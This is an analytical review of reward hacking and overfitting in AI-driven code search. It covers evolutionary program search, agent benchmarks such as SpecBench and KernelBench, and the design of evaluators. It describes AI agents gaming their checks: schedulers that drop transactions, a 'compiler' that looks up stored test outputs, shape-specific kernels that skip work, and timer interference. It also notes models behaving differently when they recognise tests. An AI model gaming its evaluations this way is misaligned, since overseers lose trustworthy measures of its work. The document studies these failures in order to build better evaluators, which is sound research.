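Selecting programs by score opens a gap between score and quality even when no candidate exploits the benchmark, because the top score among many candidates usually reflects luck as well as quality. A longer search increases both. Held-out tests confirm that the gap often grows with more search, but there is much less evidence that the programs themselves get worse.

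### What selection does to a score

Suppose that a candidate's score is

S = Q + E

where Q is its true quality on the workloads it will meet in use, and E is an error that depends on how well it happens to suit the benchmark. Timing noise averages out over repeated runs, but this error stays the same as long as the workloads do. Suppose also that Q and E are independent and equally spread out, each following a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Quality and error then contribute equally to a high score, so on average half of the winner's lead over a typical candidate is error.

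If a candidate's score is the sum of two independent standard normal draws, one of which is its true quality, scores have a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal averages about 2.5, so the best of 100 candidates scores about 2.5 × √2, or 3.5, and has a true quality of 1.8 on average. The best of 1,000 scores about 4.6 and has a true quality of 2.3. The longer search is still worth running, but it raises true quality by only half as much as it raises the score.

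The share of the lead that is error depends on how much each part varies:

error's share = variance of E ÷ (variance of Q + variance of E)

The error's share is 20% if its standard deviation is half that of quality, and 80% if it is twice that of quality. Late in a search, when the surviving candidates are about equally good, most of the differences in their scores may be error.

In this model, a longer search never lowers true quality. It could do so only if high scores came at the expense of quality. If quality Q and error E are normally distributed but correlated, the winner's expected quality falls below average only when their correlation is below −(standard deviation of Q ÷ standard deviation of E). This is impossible when the two standard deviations are equal, and requires a correlation below −0.5 when E's is twice Q's. A longer search can more easily do harm when the operator also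 pays for time and memory, because the winner's extra computing may cost more than its extra quality is worth.

Rare exploits can also make true quality fall as searches get longer. Suppose one candidate in 500 uses a loophole that gives it a score of 10 and a true quality of −2. If a search produces such a candidate, it will almost certainly select it. The chance of producing at least one is 18% with 100 candidates and 86% with 1,000.

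| Candidates | Winner's score, no exploits | True quality, no exploits | True quality, one exploit in 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | −1.4 |

These sizes don't carry over directly to AI-driven code search, because evolved candidates aren't independent. Each one starts as a copy of an earlier high scorer and inherits whatever inflated that program's score. A thousand related programs therefore give fewer separate chances of a lucky match than a thousand independent ones, but the inflation from lucky matches can build up over generations.

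### More runs of the same search

In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) tested how much published results depend on the number of attempts. They ran three frameworks, OpenEvolve, AdaEvolve and EvoX, on model placement, multi-cloud transfer, transaction scheduling and two mathematical problems. EvoX also evolves its own rule for choosing which programs to build on. Each framework had 40 separate runs of 200 rounds per task, all with the small model GPT-5 mini, whereas published comparisons usually rely on one to three runs.

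The ranking of the frameworks changed with the number of runs. On multi-cloud transfer, EvoX ranked last with one run and first with the best of 40. On model placement, the three frameworks were nearly tied with one run, averaging between 26.24 and 26.29. A paper that reports the best of three runs for each framework could easily rank the wrong one first.

On transaction scheduling, the extra runs exposed a loophole in the evaluator. AdaEvolve averaged 4,766 per run, but its best program out of 40 runs scored 21,277. That program scheduled only one transaction from each of three 100-transaction workloads. The evaluator checked that a schedule didn't repeat a transaction, but not that it included all of them. OpenEvolve's best program scored 4,973 and left out about 45 of the 300 transactions. EvoX's best program scheduled every transaction and scored 4,386.

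Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found the extreme version. A researcher who picked one run at random would have had a 5% chance of getting it, and keeping the best of three would have raised that to 15%. Both runs seem to have found it within 40 rounds, so repeating the search did more to expose the loophole than lengthening it did. EvoX reached 4,386 with complete schedules, so the scores of 4,081 to 4,348 from earlier AdaEvolve runs don't show that those programs dropped anything.

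In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026), the same team then asked whether the evolutionary part of the search justifies the extra tokens it uses. They compared the frameworks with independent sampling, in which the model writes each program from the task description alone. Researchers usually let both methods generate the same number of programs, but an evolutionary prompt also contains earlier programs, so each new candidate used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, about six times as many as an independent sample.

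Oved and colleagues gave evolution and sampling the same number of tokens and removed programs that skipped part of the task. Evolution's advantage was then 5% or less in 12 of the 15 framework-task pairs. It was 23% to 28% in the other three, which all involved the same geometry problem. On transaction scheduling, the ratio of AdaEvolve's score to sampling's fell from 5.06 to 1.02. On model placement, all three frameworks scored within 1% of sampling.

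The comparison's token limit covers only about a fifth of the evolutionary runs. Their scores were still rising at that point, while independent sampling had nearly stopped improving, so the real advantage of a long search is probably larger than these figures show. The figures are also consistent with AI-written programs beating human ones. On model placement, a result within 1% of evolution's 26.2 is still far above the human program's 21.89. However, the comparison casts doubt on how much the later rounds add.

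Evolved candidates can also be closely related. In the logs of the worst transaction-scheduling run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates reached the score it produced. Once a loophole enters the population, selection spreads it, so the runners-up are no safer than the winner. Neither paper tested the programs on larger workloads or penalized them for running time, so even the audited scores may not reflect slowdowns like those Zhou and colleagues found.

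### More steps in each search

Finding out whether the gap grows during a search requires testing the candidates on data that the search can't use. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a study listed by the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, did this with two sets of tasks. Its full text is an appendix to *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same team at the company Weco AI.

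The first set was 43 tasks from KernelBench, in which a language model rewrites GPU kernels, the small programs that each carry out a single operation on a GPU. The search measured the speed of each kernel on its own, and the held-out test measured how fast a whole model trained when using the new kernel. The second set was ten heuristic problems from ALE-Bench, a collection of programming-contest tasks such as scheduling and packing. For these, the search used a few test cases and the held-out test used the full hidden set. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 each ran three times on every task, for 100 steps per run.

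Zhao and colleagues counted a result as reward hacking if it improved the visible score but not the held-out one. By that measure, 73.8% of the KernelBench results and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench results were hacks. These figures pool runs with and without a self-critique step. In the runs without that step, the figures were 78.5% and 44.1%.

The KernelBench figure probably includes many harmless programs. If an operation takes 1% of the training time, doubling its speed shortens training by only 0.5%, which timing noise can easily hide. The researchers would then count a real but small improvement as a hack. ALE-Bench is closer to systems code, because in both a heuristic is tuned on a few inputs and then run on many others. But its figure comes from only ten problems, and the rates for Gemini 3 Pro varied by about 19 percentage points between repeats.

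On KernelBench, the gap grew from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. The study's abstract describes this as the percentage of reward hacking, while its main text describes it as the difference between the share of tasks with a visible gain and the share with a real one. Real gains can become more common even as this difference grows. For example, if the share of tasks with a real gain doubled from 13.6% to 27.2% while the share with a visible gain rose from 40% to 85%, the difference would grow from 26.4 to 57.8 points.

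Zhao and colleagues think that the early steps find most of the legitimate gains and that later selection increasingly favors programs that do well only on the visible test. That's plausible and fits the selection model's prediction for a search that has run out of real improvements, but the published figures don't rule out that real progress continues more slowly.

The study also tested whether the model could itself notice the problem, using a self-critique step called retrospection. At certain points the model received the search history, including code changes and visible scores, and judged whether the search was exploiting the benchmark. If the answer was yes, later prompts included the model's warning. The tests and the score stayed the same.

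| When the model reviewed the search | Hacking rate on KernelBench | Hacking rate on ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps, at random | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps, at random | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After every new best visible score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

It's hard to see why reviewing 15% of steps would help when reviewing 10% or 20% doesn't, so that result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. Reviewing each new best score makes more sense, since that's when an exploit would first raise the best score. This review cut the rate on KernelBench by 19 points but raised it on ALE-Bench by 21. One possible reason is that a reviewer can often spot a kernel that cheats by reading its code, but can't tell a heuristic that happens to suit a few test cases from any other heuristic.

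### Larger programs and stronger models

SpecBench uses 30 larger tasks, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. For each task, an AI agent gets a written specification and visible tests that mostly check one feature at a time. The held-out tests combine the same features and, according to Zhao and colleagues, add no new requirements. The gap is the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the held-out tests.

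On one database task, agents often wrote separate code for each type of query. One such program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that the code for joining tables had added. In a more blatant case, an agent asked to write a C compiler ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. The result passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. In this case a longer search made the result worse, because the same search had already produced a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, then discarded it for the table.

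The largest gaps grew with program size. The 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. Length explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), and it may not be the cause. Short and long tasks have almost the same number of visible tests on average (53 and 54), but the long programs have nine times as much code. The long tasks therefore have about one test per thousand lines, compared with about ten for the short tasks, so the trend could reflect sparser testing as much as size.

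Adding visible tests sometimes narrows the gap. When the researchers added tests that combine features, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9. On the C compiler it rose by 25 points, and on several other tasks it hardly changed.

Zhao and colleagues also compared three search strategies: a tree search that branches from the best program so far, a single chain of edits, and a chain that keeps a record of its best program. None was reliably better than the others. With Claude Code, an agent program from Anthropic, all three left gaps of 43 to 48 points. The tree search gave the best held-out results with OpenAI's Codex but the largest gap with the open-source OpenCode. More steps didn't close the gap for any agent, and the worst cases often got worse.

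Stronger models, as ranked by their scores on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, had smaller gaps in SpecBench. Almost every model passed nearly all of the visible tests, so the gap was roughly 100% minus the held-out pass rate, and a smaller gap just meant a better program. The score of a scheduler or a placement program has no such ceiling, and a stronger model could use its extra ability to raise the visible score further as well as to write better code.

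The three models in the earlier study have no consistent ranking by hacking rate. On KernelBench, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate (84.0%) and GPT-5.1-Codex the lowest (70.5%), but on ALE-Bench GPT-5.1-Codex had the highest (55.7%) and Claude Opus 4.5 the lowest (33.3%). The models are too similar in age and ability to show much of a trend.

SpecBench measures whether a program gives the right output. It doesn't compare running times or test how a program scales, so it provides little evidence about the time and memory weaknesses that Zhou and colleagues found.

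### An agent that improved by held-out results

One result suggests the opposite. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe AIDE², a system in which one AI agent rewrites the code of another agent that optimises programs. It proposed 99 rewrites over eight days and kept seven. The rewritten agent used the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, throughout, so any improvement came from the code that controlled the search.

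The researchers then measured reward hacking on GPU kernels, which had played no part in the selection. They looked at 38 pairings of a kernel with a model that could train with it. A kernel counted as a hack if it was more than 2% faster on its own but in training either crashed or kept less than half of that speedup.

| Agent | Hacking rate | Pairings, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 55% | 21 |
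| Best agent after 47 rewrites | 39% | 15 |
| Best agent after 85 rewrites | 32% | 12 |
| Human-built agent | 39% | 15 |

With so few pairings, the drop from 21 to 12 is about two standard errors, so it's probably real, but its size is uncertain. The final agent's lead of three pairings over the human-built one could easily be due to chance. These rates can't be compared with the 78.5% in the earlier study, which used a different definition and 100-step searches instead of 20-step ones.

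The way AIDE² chose its rewrites probably explains much of the drop. The agent under test saw only visible scores, but the outer search kept a rewrite only if the programs it produced did better on hidden data. Of the rewrites that ran properly but failed this test, about a quarter had beaten the current agent on the visible scores. A search that used visible scores to choose rewrites would have favored some of those. The result therefore shows that a search can move toward less narrow programs when it selects rewrites using held-out results, but not that long searches do so on their own.

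The researchers don't know which rewrites caused the change. Every code-writing prompt in the final agent includes a reminder that the score will be based on hidden data, and this reminder may have helped. The agent also has a rule meant to avoid choosing programs that scored high by luck, but when the researchers replayed the rule on their records, it had never changed the agent's choice.

A search that uses hidden data to make 99 decisions is also optimizing for that data, so the winning rewrite's score on it will partly reflect luck. Srikanth and colleagues checked for this with four benchmarks that the search had never used. The final agent beat the starting one on all four, so at least part of the improvement was real.

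### Do fewer exploits mean less narrow code?

Some current models seem to cheat much less than others. The security company Gray Swan tested models on 25 scenarios in which they could get a high score without completing the task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. The rate was 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. Gemini 3.8 Flash is newer than many of the models in this section, so a recent release evidently doesn't guarantee a low rate.

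GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate may not hold in ordinary work, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post on the blog thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did.

Even a true exploit rate of 0.8% would matter in a long search, because 100 independent candidates would have a 55% chance of including at least one that exploits a loophole, and the search would probably select it. The search would discard failed attempts because they get low scores. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) first checked the OpenAI o3 runs with unusually high scores, then read every run on the affected tasks and found far more attempts, many of which had failed.

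Narrow fitting would remain even without deliberate exploits. In the selection model, removing the exploits would raise the true quality of the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates from −1.4 to 2.3, but that candidate would still score 4.6. The remaining gap would arise even if none of the 1,000 schedulers contained a deliberate exploit, because the one with the highest score on five batches would still tend to be the one that suits those batches best.

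SpecBench supports this distinction. Zhao and colleagues sorted the programs by type of failure and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Most of the gap came from unhandled edge cases or from features that worked separately but not together. The Gray Swan scenarios measure deliberate exploits, while the AIDE² kernel tests are closer to measuring the more common failures, because a kernel can count as a hack there even if its code contains no trick.

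Stronger models might still produce less narrow code for other reasons. They may recognise that a nested loop will be too slow on a large cluster, or know which cases a benchmark leaves out. But if the slow loop scores higher, that knowledge helps only when the model writes lower-scoring code, which the search tends to discard. No published study appears to have measured both exploits and held-out performance in systems code for the same current models. A direct test would run one search with a model that rarely cheats and another with a model that often does, remove candidates with obvious exploits, and compare the best remaining candidate from each search on larger and unfamiliar workloads.

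## What do narrow tests miss in AI-written GPU kernels?

The best measurements of both exploits and narrow fitting come from GPU kernels, small programs that carry out operations such as multiplying two matrices. Kernels are easy to measure because their correct outputs are known and they run quickly enough to test many times. PyTorch, a widely used library for building AI models, has a ready-made kernel for each common operation. A custom kernel can be faster, often because it fuses several operations and avoids sending intermediate results to the GPU's memory and back.

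KernelBench, which Stanford researchers released in 2025, has 250 problems: 100 single operations (Level 1), 100 chains of operations (Level 2) and 50 whole models (Level 3). For each problem, the language model gets a PyTorch program and the code that generates its test inputs, and writes a replacement for the program. The evaluator runs both programs on random inputs and checks that their outputs agree within a small tolerance. The speedup is the PyTorch program's running time divided by the replacement's. In the original version of the benchmark, a problem's inputs had the same shapes in every test, and their values were mostly random numbers between 0 and 1.

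### Interfering with the measurement

Some kernels score well by interfering with the timer or the correctness check, so the result no longer reflects the work done. These kernels aren't really fast on any input. In July 2025, CUDA-L1, which trains a model to write kernels by reinforcement learning, found such interference in 82 of 250 generated kernels.

A larger count comes from *SOL-ExecBench*, in which Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA ran AI agents on 235 kernel problems taken from recent models and rejected 589 submissions (14.5%). Of these, 259 (6.4% of all submissions) calculated with fewer digits than the task required, which is a different fault because such kernels do run faster. The other rejections make up about 8% of submissions.

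The 8% can't be compared directly with the third of kernels in CUDA-L1. It covers every submission, including many that would never have become an agent's final answer, and it counts only the interference that the checks detected. The researchers had also removed problems whose wording the agents could exploit.

### Good only on the measured inputs

Other kernels do run fast in the test, but only because of the particular test inputs. The simplest case is an input that is too small. A GPU takes a few microseconds to start a kernel, however little work the kernel does. The paper on Kevin, another kernel-writing model from July 2025, points out that this launch overhead can dominate the timing when the arrays are small. The following example uses invented numbers. Each launch takes 5 microseconds, and the new kernel replaces four PyTorch kernels but takes three times as long to do the calculation.

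| Input | PyTorch, four launches | New kernel, one launch | New kernel's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20 + 2 = 22 µs | 5 + 6 = 11 µs | Twice as fast |
| 1,000 times larger | 20 + 2,000 = 2,020 µs | 5 + 6,000 = 6,005 µs | Three times slower |

KernelBench's developers have since enlarged the inputs. *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for Huawei's AI chips, uses inputs ranging from about one million to 300 million numbers, so a kernel that suits only one size loses credit at the others.

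Reduced precision is harder to judge. A 32-bit number holds about seven significant digits and a 16-bit number about three, but GPUs calculate much faster with 16-bit numbers. A kernel can convert its inputs to 16 bits, calculate with them, and convert the result back, and the output still passes if the test's tolerance is loose. Lin and colleagues tightened their tolerances in response, but they accept lower precision if the output meets the new limit, since some tasks don't need all seven digits.

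A kernel can also be correct only for particular input values. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, describe a kernel that GPT-5.5 wrote for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The kernel returned the input unchanged if it had exactly the same shape as the benchmark's array, and computed ReLU only for other shapes. The test values were never negative, so the output was correct, and the measured speedup was 374-fold. Exposing the error requires testing negative numbers in the original shape, because the kernel handles other shapes correctly.

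Simple arithmetic could have raised suspicion too. Lin and colleagues calculate a lower limit on the running time of every problem:

minimum time = the larger of (calculations ÷ the GPU's peak rate) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

The ReLU array holds 1.6 billion 4-byte numbers, so a real kernel has to read 6.4 GB and write 6.4 GB. This takes at least 2.7 milliseconds at the test GPU's memory bandwidth of 4.8 TB per second. A real kernel could be 374 times faster than PyTorch only if PyTorch took at least about a second. Lin and colleagues inspect any kernel that runs faster than its minimum possible time, but a kernel that works only on a narrow range of inputs can run slower than that and avoid inspection.

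### Which inputs should a test vary?

Researchers disagree about whether a kernel that works well for only one shape is faulty. Zhang and colleagues kept the shapes fixed on purpose. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 wrote a loop for exactly 64 channels, which let the compiler unroll it and keep the intermediate values in the GPU's fastest storage. The kernel ran 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch. Human engineers also tailor kernels to specific shapes, and testing on other shapes would penalise that.

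Gao and colleagues, by contrast, vary the shapes for every operation. At least half of the public cases have awkward dimensions, often prime numbers, that don't line up with the chip's memory transfers. They also vary the values, from all zeros to the largest numbers a format can hold, and keep 80 hidden cases per operation alongside the 20 public ones. Huawei had not opened the leaderboard when Gao and colleagues published the benchmark, so no results yet show how much difference this makes.

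Each approach suits different dimensions. The number of channels in a finished model never changes, but the number of users and the length of their texts change constantly. A typical SOL-ExecBench problem keeps the model's own dimensions and varies the batch size from 1 to 64 and the text length from 128 to 8,192 tokens across about 16 workloads.

### How much of the speedup survived

Zhang and colleagues, at Meta and Stanford, corrected KernelBench in two ways and retested seven models. Each model wrote five kernels per problem without feedback, and the researchers kept the fastest correct one.

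The first correction was to the baseline. Recent NVIDIA GPUs have a mode called TF32, which speeds up matrix multiplication by keeping only about three digits of each input. PyTorch users can turn it on with one line of code, but KernelBench left it off. A generated kernel could therefore look fast just because it used hardware that the baseline did not.

The second correction was a set of hidden tests. A kernel had to give the right output on the original inputs and on the same inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. These tests also caught unintentional mistakes. One kernel calculated a variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, which is correct algebra but loses precision when the two are close. For the numbers 1,000 and 1,002, it subtracts 1,002,001 from 1,002,002 to get 1, so an error in the seventh digit could turn the answer into 0 or 2. The kernel passed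 on the original inputs but failed when the researchers made them larger or smaller.

With both corrections, GPT-5.5's average speedup over PyTorch fell from 1.43 to 0.88, or from an apparent 43% faster to 12% slower. These averages are geometric means, so a kernel that is twice as fast cancels one that is half as fast.

| Model | Average speed (PyTorch = 1) | Problems where it beat PyTorch | Problems where it used less memory |
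|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 53.0% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.80 | 51.4% | 57.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.61 | 39.7% | 54.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.60 | 42.1% | 55.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.57 | 40.5% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 42.9% | 63.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.47 | 40.9% | 61.9% |

Most of the drop comes from the baseline, so it is weaker evidence about narrow tests than the headline suggests. On chains of operations, turning on TF32 cut GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests lowered it only slightly further, to 0.85. The hidden tests had a larger effect on single operations. They cut the speedup from 1.37 to 1.17, and TF32 then cut it to 0.90. A few extreme kernels can account for much of such a change. The ReLU kernel with a 374-fold speedup raises an average over 100 problems by about 6% on its own.

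At least one model's kernel failed the hidden tests on 35 of the 250 problems. The share of kernels that depend on the test values is lower, because a problem counts even if only one model's kernel failed.

The TF32 baseline is arguably unfair to a kernel that keeps all seven digits, because the baseline keeps only about three in its matrix multiplications. Lin and colleagues reject some kernels for a similar loss of precision. Whether the lost digits matter depends on the user. When Zhang and colleagues used the same 16-bit format for both PyTorch and the generated kernels, GPT-5.5's kernels for chains of operations averaged 1.63 times PyTorch's speed, so the models can write fast kernels under some conditions.

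The researchers also had to remove three problems in which the reference always outputs zero, so GPT-5.5 wrote kernels that just returned zeros, with speedups of 71x, 34x and 235x. These kernels were correct for every possible input, so no hidden test could have rejected them. Keeping the three problems would have raised GPT-5.5's corrected average on chains of operations from 0.85 to about 0.98.

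Tightening the tolerance can also distort the average speedup. When the researchers made it ten times stricter, GPT-5.5 solved 83% of the single-operation problems, down from 99%, because adding a million numbers in a different order gives a slightly different sum. But its average speedup rose from 0.90 to 1.25, because the average includes only kernels that pass and the kernels that now failed were mostly slow.

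KernelBench had never scored memory use. GPT-5.5's kernels had higher peak memory use than PyTorch on 28% of problems. They saved memory on 82% of single operations but only 36% of whole models, where running out of memory is more likely.

All of these kernels came from a single round of writing. In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on GPT-6 Sol up to 100 attempts per problem, with feedback after each. It beat PyTorch on 94% of the whole-model problems (47 of 50), compared with 32% for GPT-5.5 in the corrected test. The model, the number of attempts and the test procedure all differ, so the two results don't show how much of the gain comes from search. Some of the gain may also come from fitting the kernels more closely to the test, which Zhao and colleagues saw increase with more steps on KernelBench tasks.

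### The kernels that passed

Zhang and colleagues then audited 453 kernels that had passed the hidden tests and still beat the corrected baseline. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 to check, each from the code, whether every kernel did what the reference does. Both models flagged the same six kernels. The researchers reviewed these by hand, accepted two as ordinary specialisation to a shape, and classified the other four (0.9% of the 453) as hacks.

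That share is probably too low. GPT-5.5 alone flagged another 34 kernels, and Claude alone flagged another eight. The researchers describe most of GPT-5.5's 34 as differences in rare cases, such as how a kernel treats invalid numbers, but they describe Claude's eight as incorrect algebra that happened to stay within the tolerance. Adding Claude's eight to the four already counted would give 12 kernels (2.6%) that are wrong by the researchers' own account.

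The hidden tests missed four confirmed hacks. One kernel averaged a billion random entries and matched each entry with the wrong label, but with that many random numbers, the average came out almost the same. Another used a fixed constant where the reference calculates a length, which works as long as none of the 32 clusters is empty. A third, which gained only 2% in speed, started a network from zeros instead of random values, and the difference faded over 512 steps.

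The fourth kernel probably has no correctness fault. It multiplies 32,768 numbers in a row and records each running product. Once the product becomes too small for the computer to represent, it rounds to zero, and the kernel stops and leaves the rest as zeros. The remaining products would be zero anyway as long as the later numbers are finite, though one judge argued that numbers larger than 1 would make the answers wrong. The kernel's speed, however, depends on the benchmark's inputs. With random numbers between 0 and 1, the product reaches zero within about 150 steps, so the kernel skips more than 99% of the work. With numbers close to 1, it might have to do all of it. The hidden tests couldn't detect this difference in speed because the researchers timed every kernel only on the original inputs.

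When the researchers removed the test inputs from the prompts for these four problems, the models wrote kernels without the faults. Another attempt with the old prompts might also have produced sound kernels, since each model's output varies between attempts.

### Inside a serving framework

A kernel can pass its own tests and still harm the system that uses it. *RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) draws 31 tasks from changes that engineers made to open-source AI frameworks, including PyTorch and vLLM, which runs language models for users. The tasks use Triton, a Python-based language for writing kernels. The benchmark inserts each generated kernel into the framework and measures whether it passes the unit tests, whether the language model still answers benchmark questions as accurately, and how quickly the model produces its first token and each later one. To succeed,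 a kernel must preserve accuracy and reach at least 98% of the speed of the engineers' version.

Of 155 attempts by five model configurations, 67 (43%) passed every unit test, but only 29 (19%) succeeded overall. More than half of the kernels that looked correct in isolation therefore made the model that used them less accurate or slower.

One AI-written kernel split a long sum into parts that the GPU added in whatever order they finished. Computers round after every addition, so the order slightly changes the result. The kernel also rounded its partial sums differently from the engineers' version. Each error was tiny, and the kernel passed all its unit tests, but the errors built up over dozens of layers and thousands of tokens until the model solved fewer maths problems. A stricter unit test wouldn't easily fix this, because the error a system can tolerate depends on the number of layers,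 the length of the texts and the precision of the rest of the model.

End-to-end measurement should also make interference much harder. A separate program times the whole response, and later calculations use the kernel's output, so any work the kernel leaves undone either delays the response or corrupts it. Huang and colleagues base this claim on the design of their tests and don't report trying it on hacked kernels.

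Their tests can still miss a slow kernel if it takes up so little of the total time that the slowdown stays within the 2% allowance. They can also miss a kernel that fails on rare inputs, because those failures may not change the average accuracy, and they don't count memory use toward success. The results come from a small set of tasks on RTX 3090 GPUs, with models from before April 2026, so the 19% is weak evidence of what current models can do.

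### From kernels to schedulers

A kernel has one correct output for a given input, apart from rounding, so an evaluator can change the inputs and check whether the output is still right. Schedulers and placement programs lack this check. A scheduler can return a valid but poor schedule, so AIChilles compares each evolved program with the human-written one.

Some of the kernel tests don't require a known correct answer. For example, multiplying every model's demand by ten shouldn't change where a placement program puts the models, but it changed where OpenEvolve's program put them in the earlier example. The test can't show which of the two placements is better, and a program that chooses the same poor placement at both demand levels will pass.

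Lower limits on completion time can also be used to check transaction schedules. In the earlier example, two transactions write to the same record. One holds it for four units of time and the other for one, so no complete schedule can finish in less than five, and a program that reports four has left something out. Checking against such a limit would probably have caught the AdaEvolve program that scheduled only one transaction in every hundred.

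The closest parallel to RealisticTritonBench would be to run an evolved scheduler inside a working database. The scheduler's running time would then delay the batch, so nobody would have to set a score penalty for each second it takes. But the test would still reveal a slowdown on large batches only if the database received large batches. The kernel studies offer little guidance on this problem, because a kernel's reference implementation largely fixes how much work the kernel has to do, while a scheduler can try every transaction in every position.

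## How should an evaluator be built so that a high score means a good program?

If every candidate ran inside a working database, a slow scheduler would delay its own batches, but this is rarely practical for a search with hundreds of candidates. Most searches will still score programs in simulators, so developers have to choose the workloads, the scoring formula and the limits more carefully. Researchers have recommended many changes of this kind but tested few of them.

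### More varied workloads

One of the Berkeley group's tasks was congestion control, which sets how fast computers send data over a shared network. Cheng and colleagues scored candidates on a simulation in which ten senders start transmitting to one busy receiver at almost the same time. The evolved program started new senders at a tenth of the link's full rate instead of at the full rate, as the original had, which shortened the average queue by 49% with nearly the same throughput.

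Ten senders that each start at a tenth of the link's rate exactly fill the link. A hundred would send ten times what it can carry, and a single sender would at first leave 90% of it unused. Cheng and colleagues present the cautious start as a counterintuitive discovery. It may be a good idea in general, but the search may have settled on one tenth because the test had ten senders. Running the program with 1, 10 and 100 senders would show whether one tenth works well in general or only with ten senders.

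Adding workloads at random is a slow way to cover rare cases. A random set of five workloads has a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of missing a kind that makes up 5% of real traffic, and a set of 60 has a 5% chance of missing it. A kind that makes up 1% of traffic is absent from a set of 60 more than half the time. Developers can do better by choosing workloads that differ from one another. In processor design, *Agentic Architect* used training workloads that covered a wide range of cache-miss or branch-misprediction rates.

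Adding workloads helps only if failing on one of them clearly lowers the score. A program that gains 5% on 59 workloads and loses 50% on the sixtieth still gains 4% on average. An evaluator can prevent this by also rejecting any candidate that falls more than, say, 10% behind the baseline on a single workload. This rule will also reject some programs that an operator would have been glad to have.

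### The spot-instance experiment

The Berkeley advice to use varied workloads is based on the spot-instance experiment, in which searching on 3% of the training traces gave results that looked similar to those from searching on all of them. Cheng and colleagues used 30% of their traces, which record when spot instances were available, for training and the other 70% for testing. The smaller search therefore used just under 1% of all the traces.

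The researchers published the results only as curves and gave no figure for the loss on unseen workloads that their main text describes.

The experiment also varied the number of traces, while the claim is about their variety. A 3% sample could still contain several availability patterns. A better test would give two searches the same number of traces, with one search getting traces from a single pattern and the other getting traces from many, and compare the resulting policies on the other 70%.

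### Reporting on traces that the search has used

For the main spot-instance result, the search used 30% of the traces, and Cheng and colleagues reported the savings on all of them. This is better than reporting only on the traces used in the search, but it isn't a clean held-out test because those traces are included. The evolved policy's average savings were 7% higher than those of Uniform Progress, the best published policy. That could mean 7% on every trace, or 14% on the traces used in the search and 4% on the rest.

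If the published 7% gain is a plain average over traces, the traces not used in the search must have improved by at least 2.8% on average. No single trace improved by more than 16.7%, so the search traces, which are 30% of the total, can contribute at most 0.3 × 16.7, or 5 points, of the 7-point average. The other 70% must contribute the remaining 2 points.

The second paper's result has no such lower bound. A framework called GEPA produced a policy that was 6% better on average and up to 35% better on a single trace. An average gain of 20% on the search traces would produce the whole 6%, even if the policy did no better on the others.

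The same paper compares three frameworks with two language models each, and in four of the six combinations the average cost was higher than with Uniform Progress. Those searches may have overfitted their sample of traces or found nothing better even on the sample. Separate scores for the 30% and the 70% would show which happened, and calculating them would not have required any new runs.

### Why held-out workloads wear out

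A held-out set gives unbiased scores only as long as nobody uses it to choose anything. Suppose ten searches return programs that each truly save 5%, and the held-out measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the ten measured savings will be about 8.1% on average. A developer who picks that program and reports its score overstates the saving by more than half, even though none of the searches used the held-out workloads.

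If a developer finds a crash on a held-out workload, adds a rule to the evaluator and repeats the search, passing that workload is no longer much evidence that a program can handle unfamiliar inputs. The repair is still worth making, but the workload now counts as one used in the search, and a new held-out workload has to replace it.

Developers who run many searches need three sets of workloads: one to score candidates, one to choose among finished runs and correct the evaluator, and one for a single final measurement. Cheng and colleagues recommend a separate validation set. Google Cloud's undated advice page for AlphaEvolve users, *Reward hacking prevention*, recommends testing winners on held-out data after the experiment. This is safe if developers do it once.

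Held-out tests are less precise when the benchmark is small. If a program's gain varies between workloads with a standard deviation of 5 points, its average gain has a standard error of about 0.6 points over 70 held-out workloads, but 2.2 points over five. The table-reordering benchmark has only five tables in total. A developer can generate new batches of transactions in seconds, but realistic tables and network traces are harder to obtain.

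### When one property can buy another

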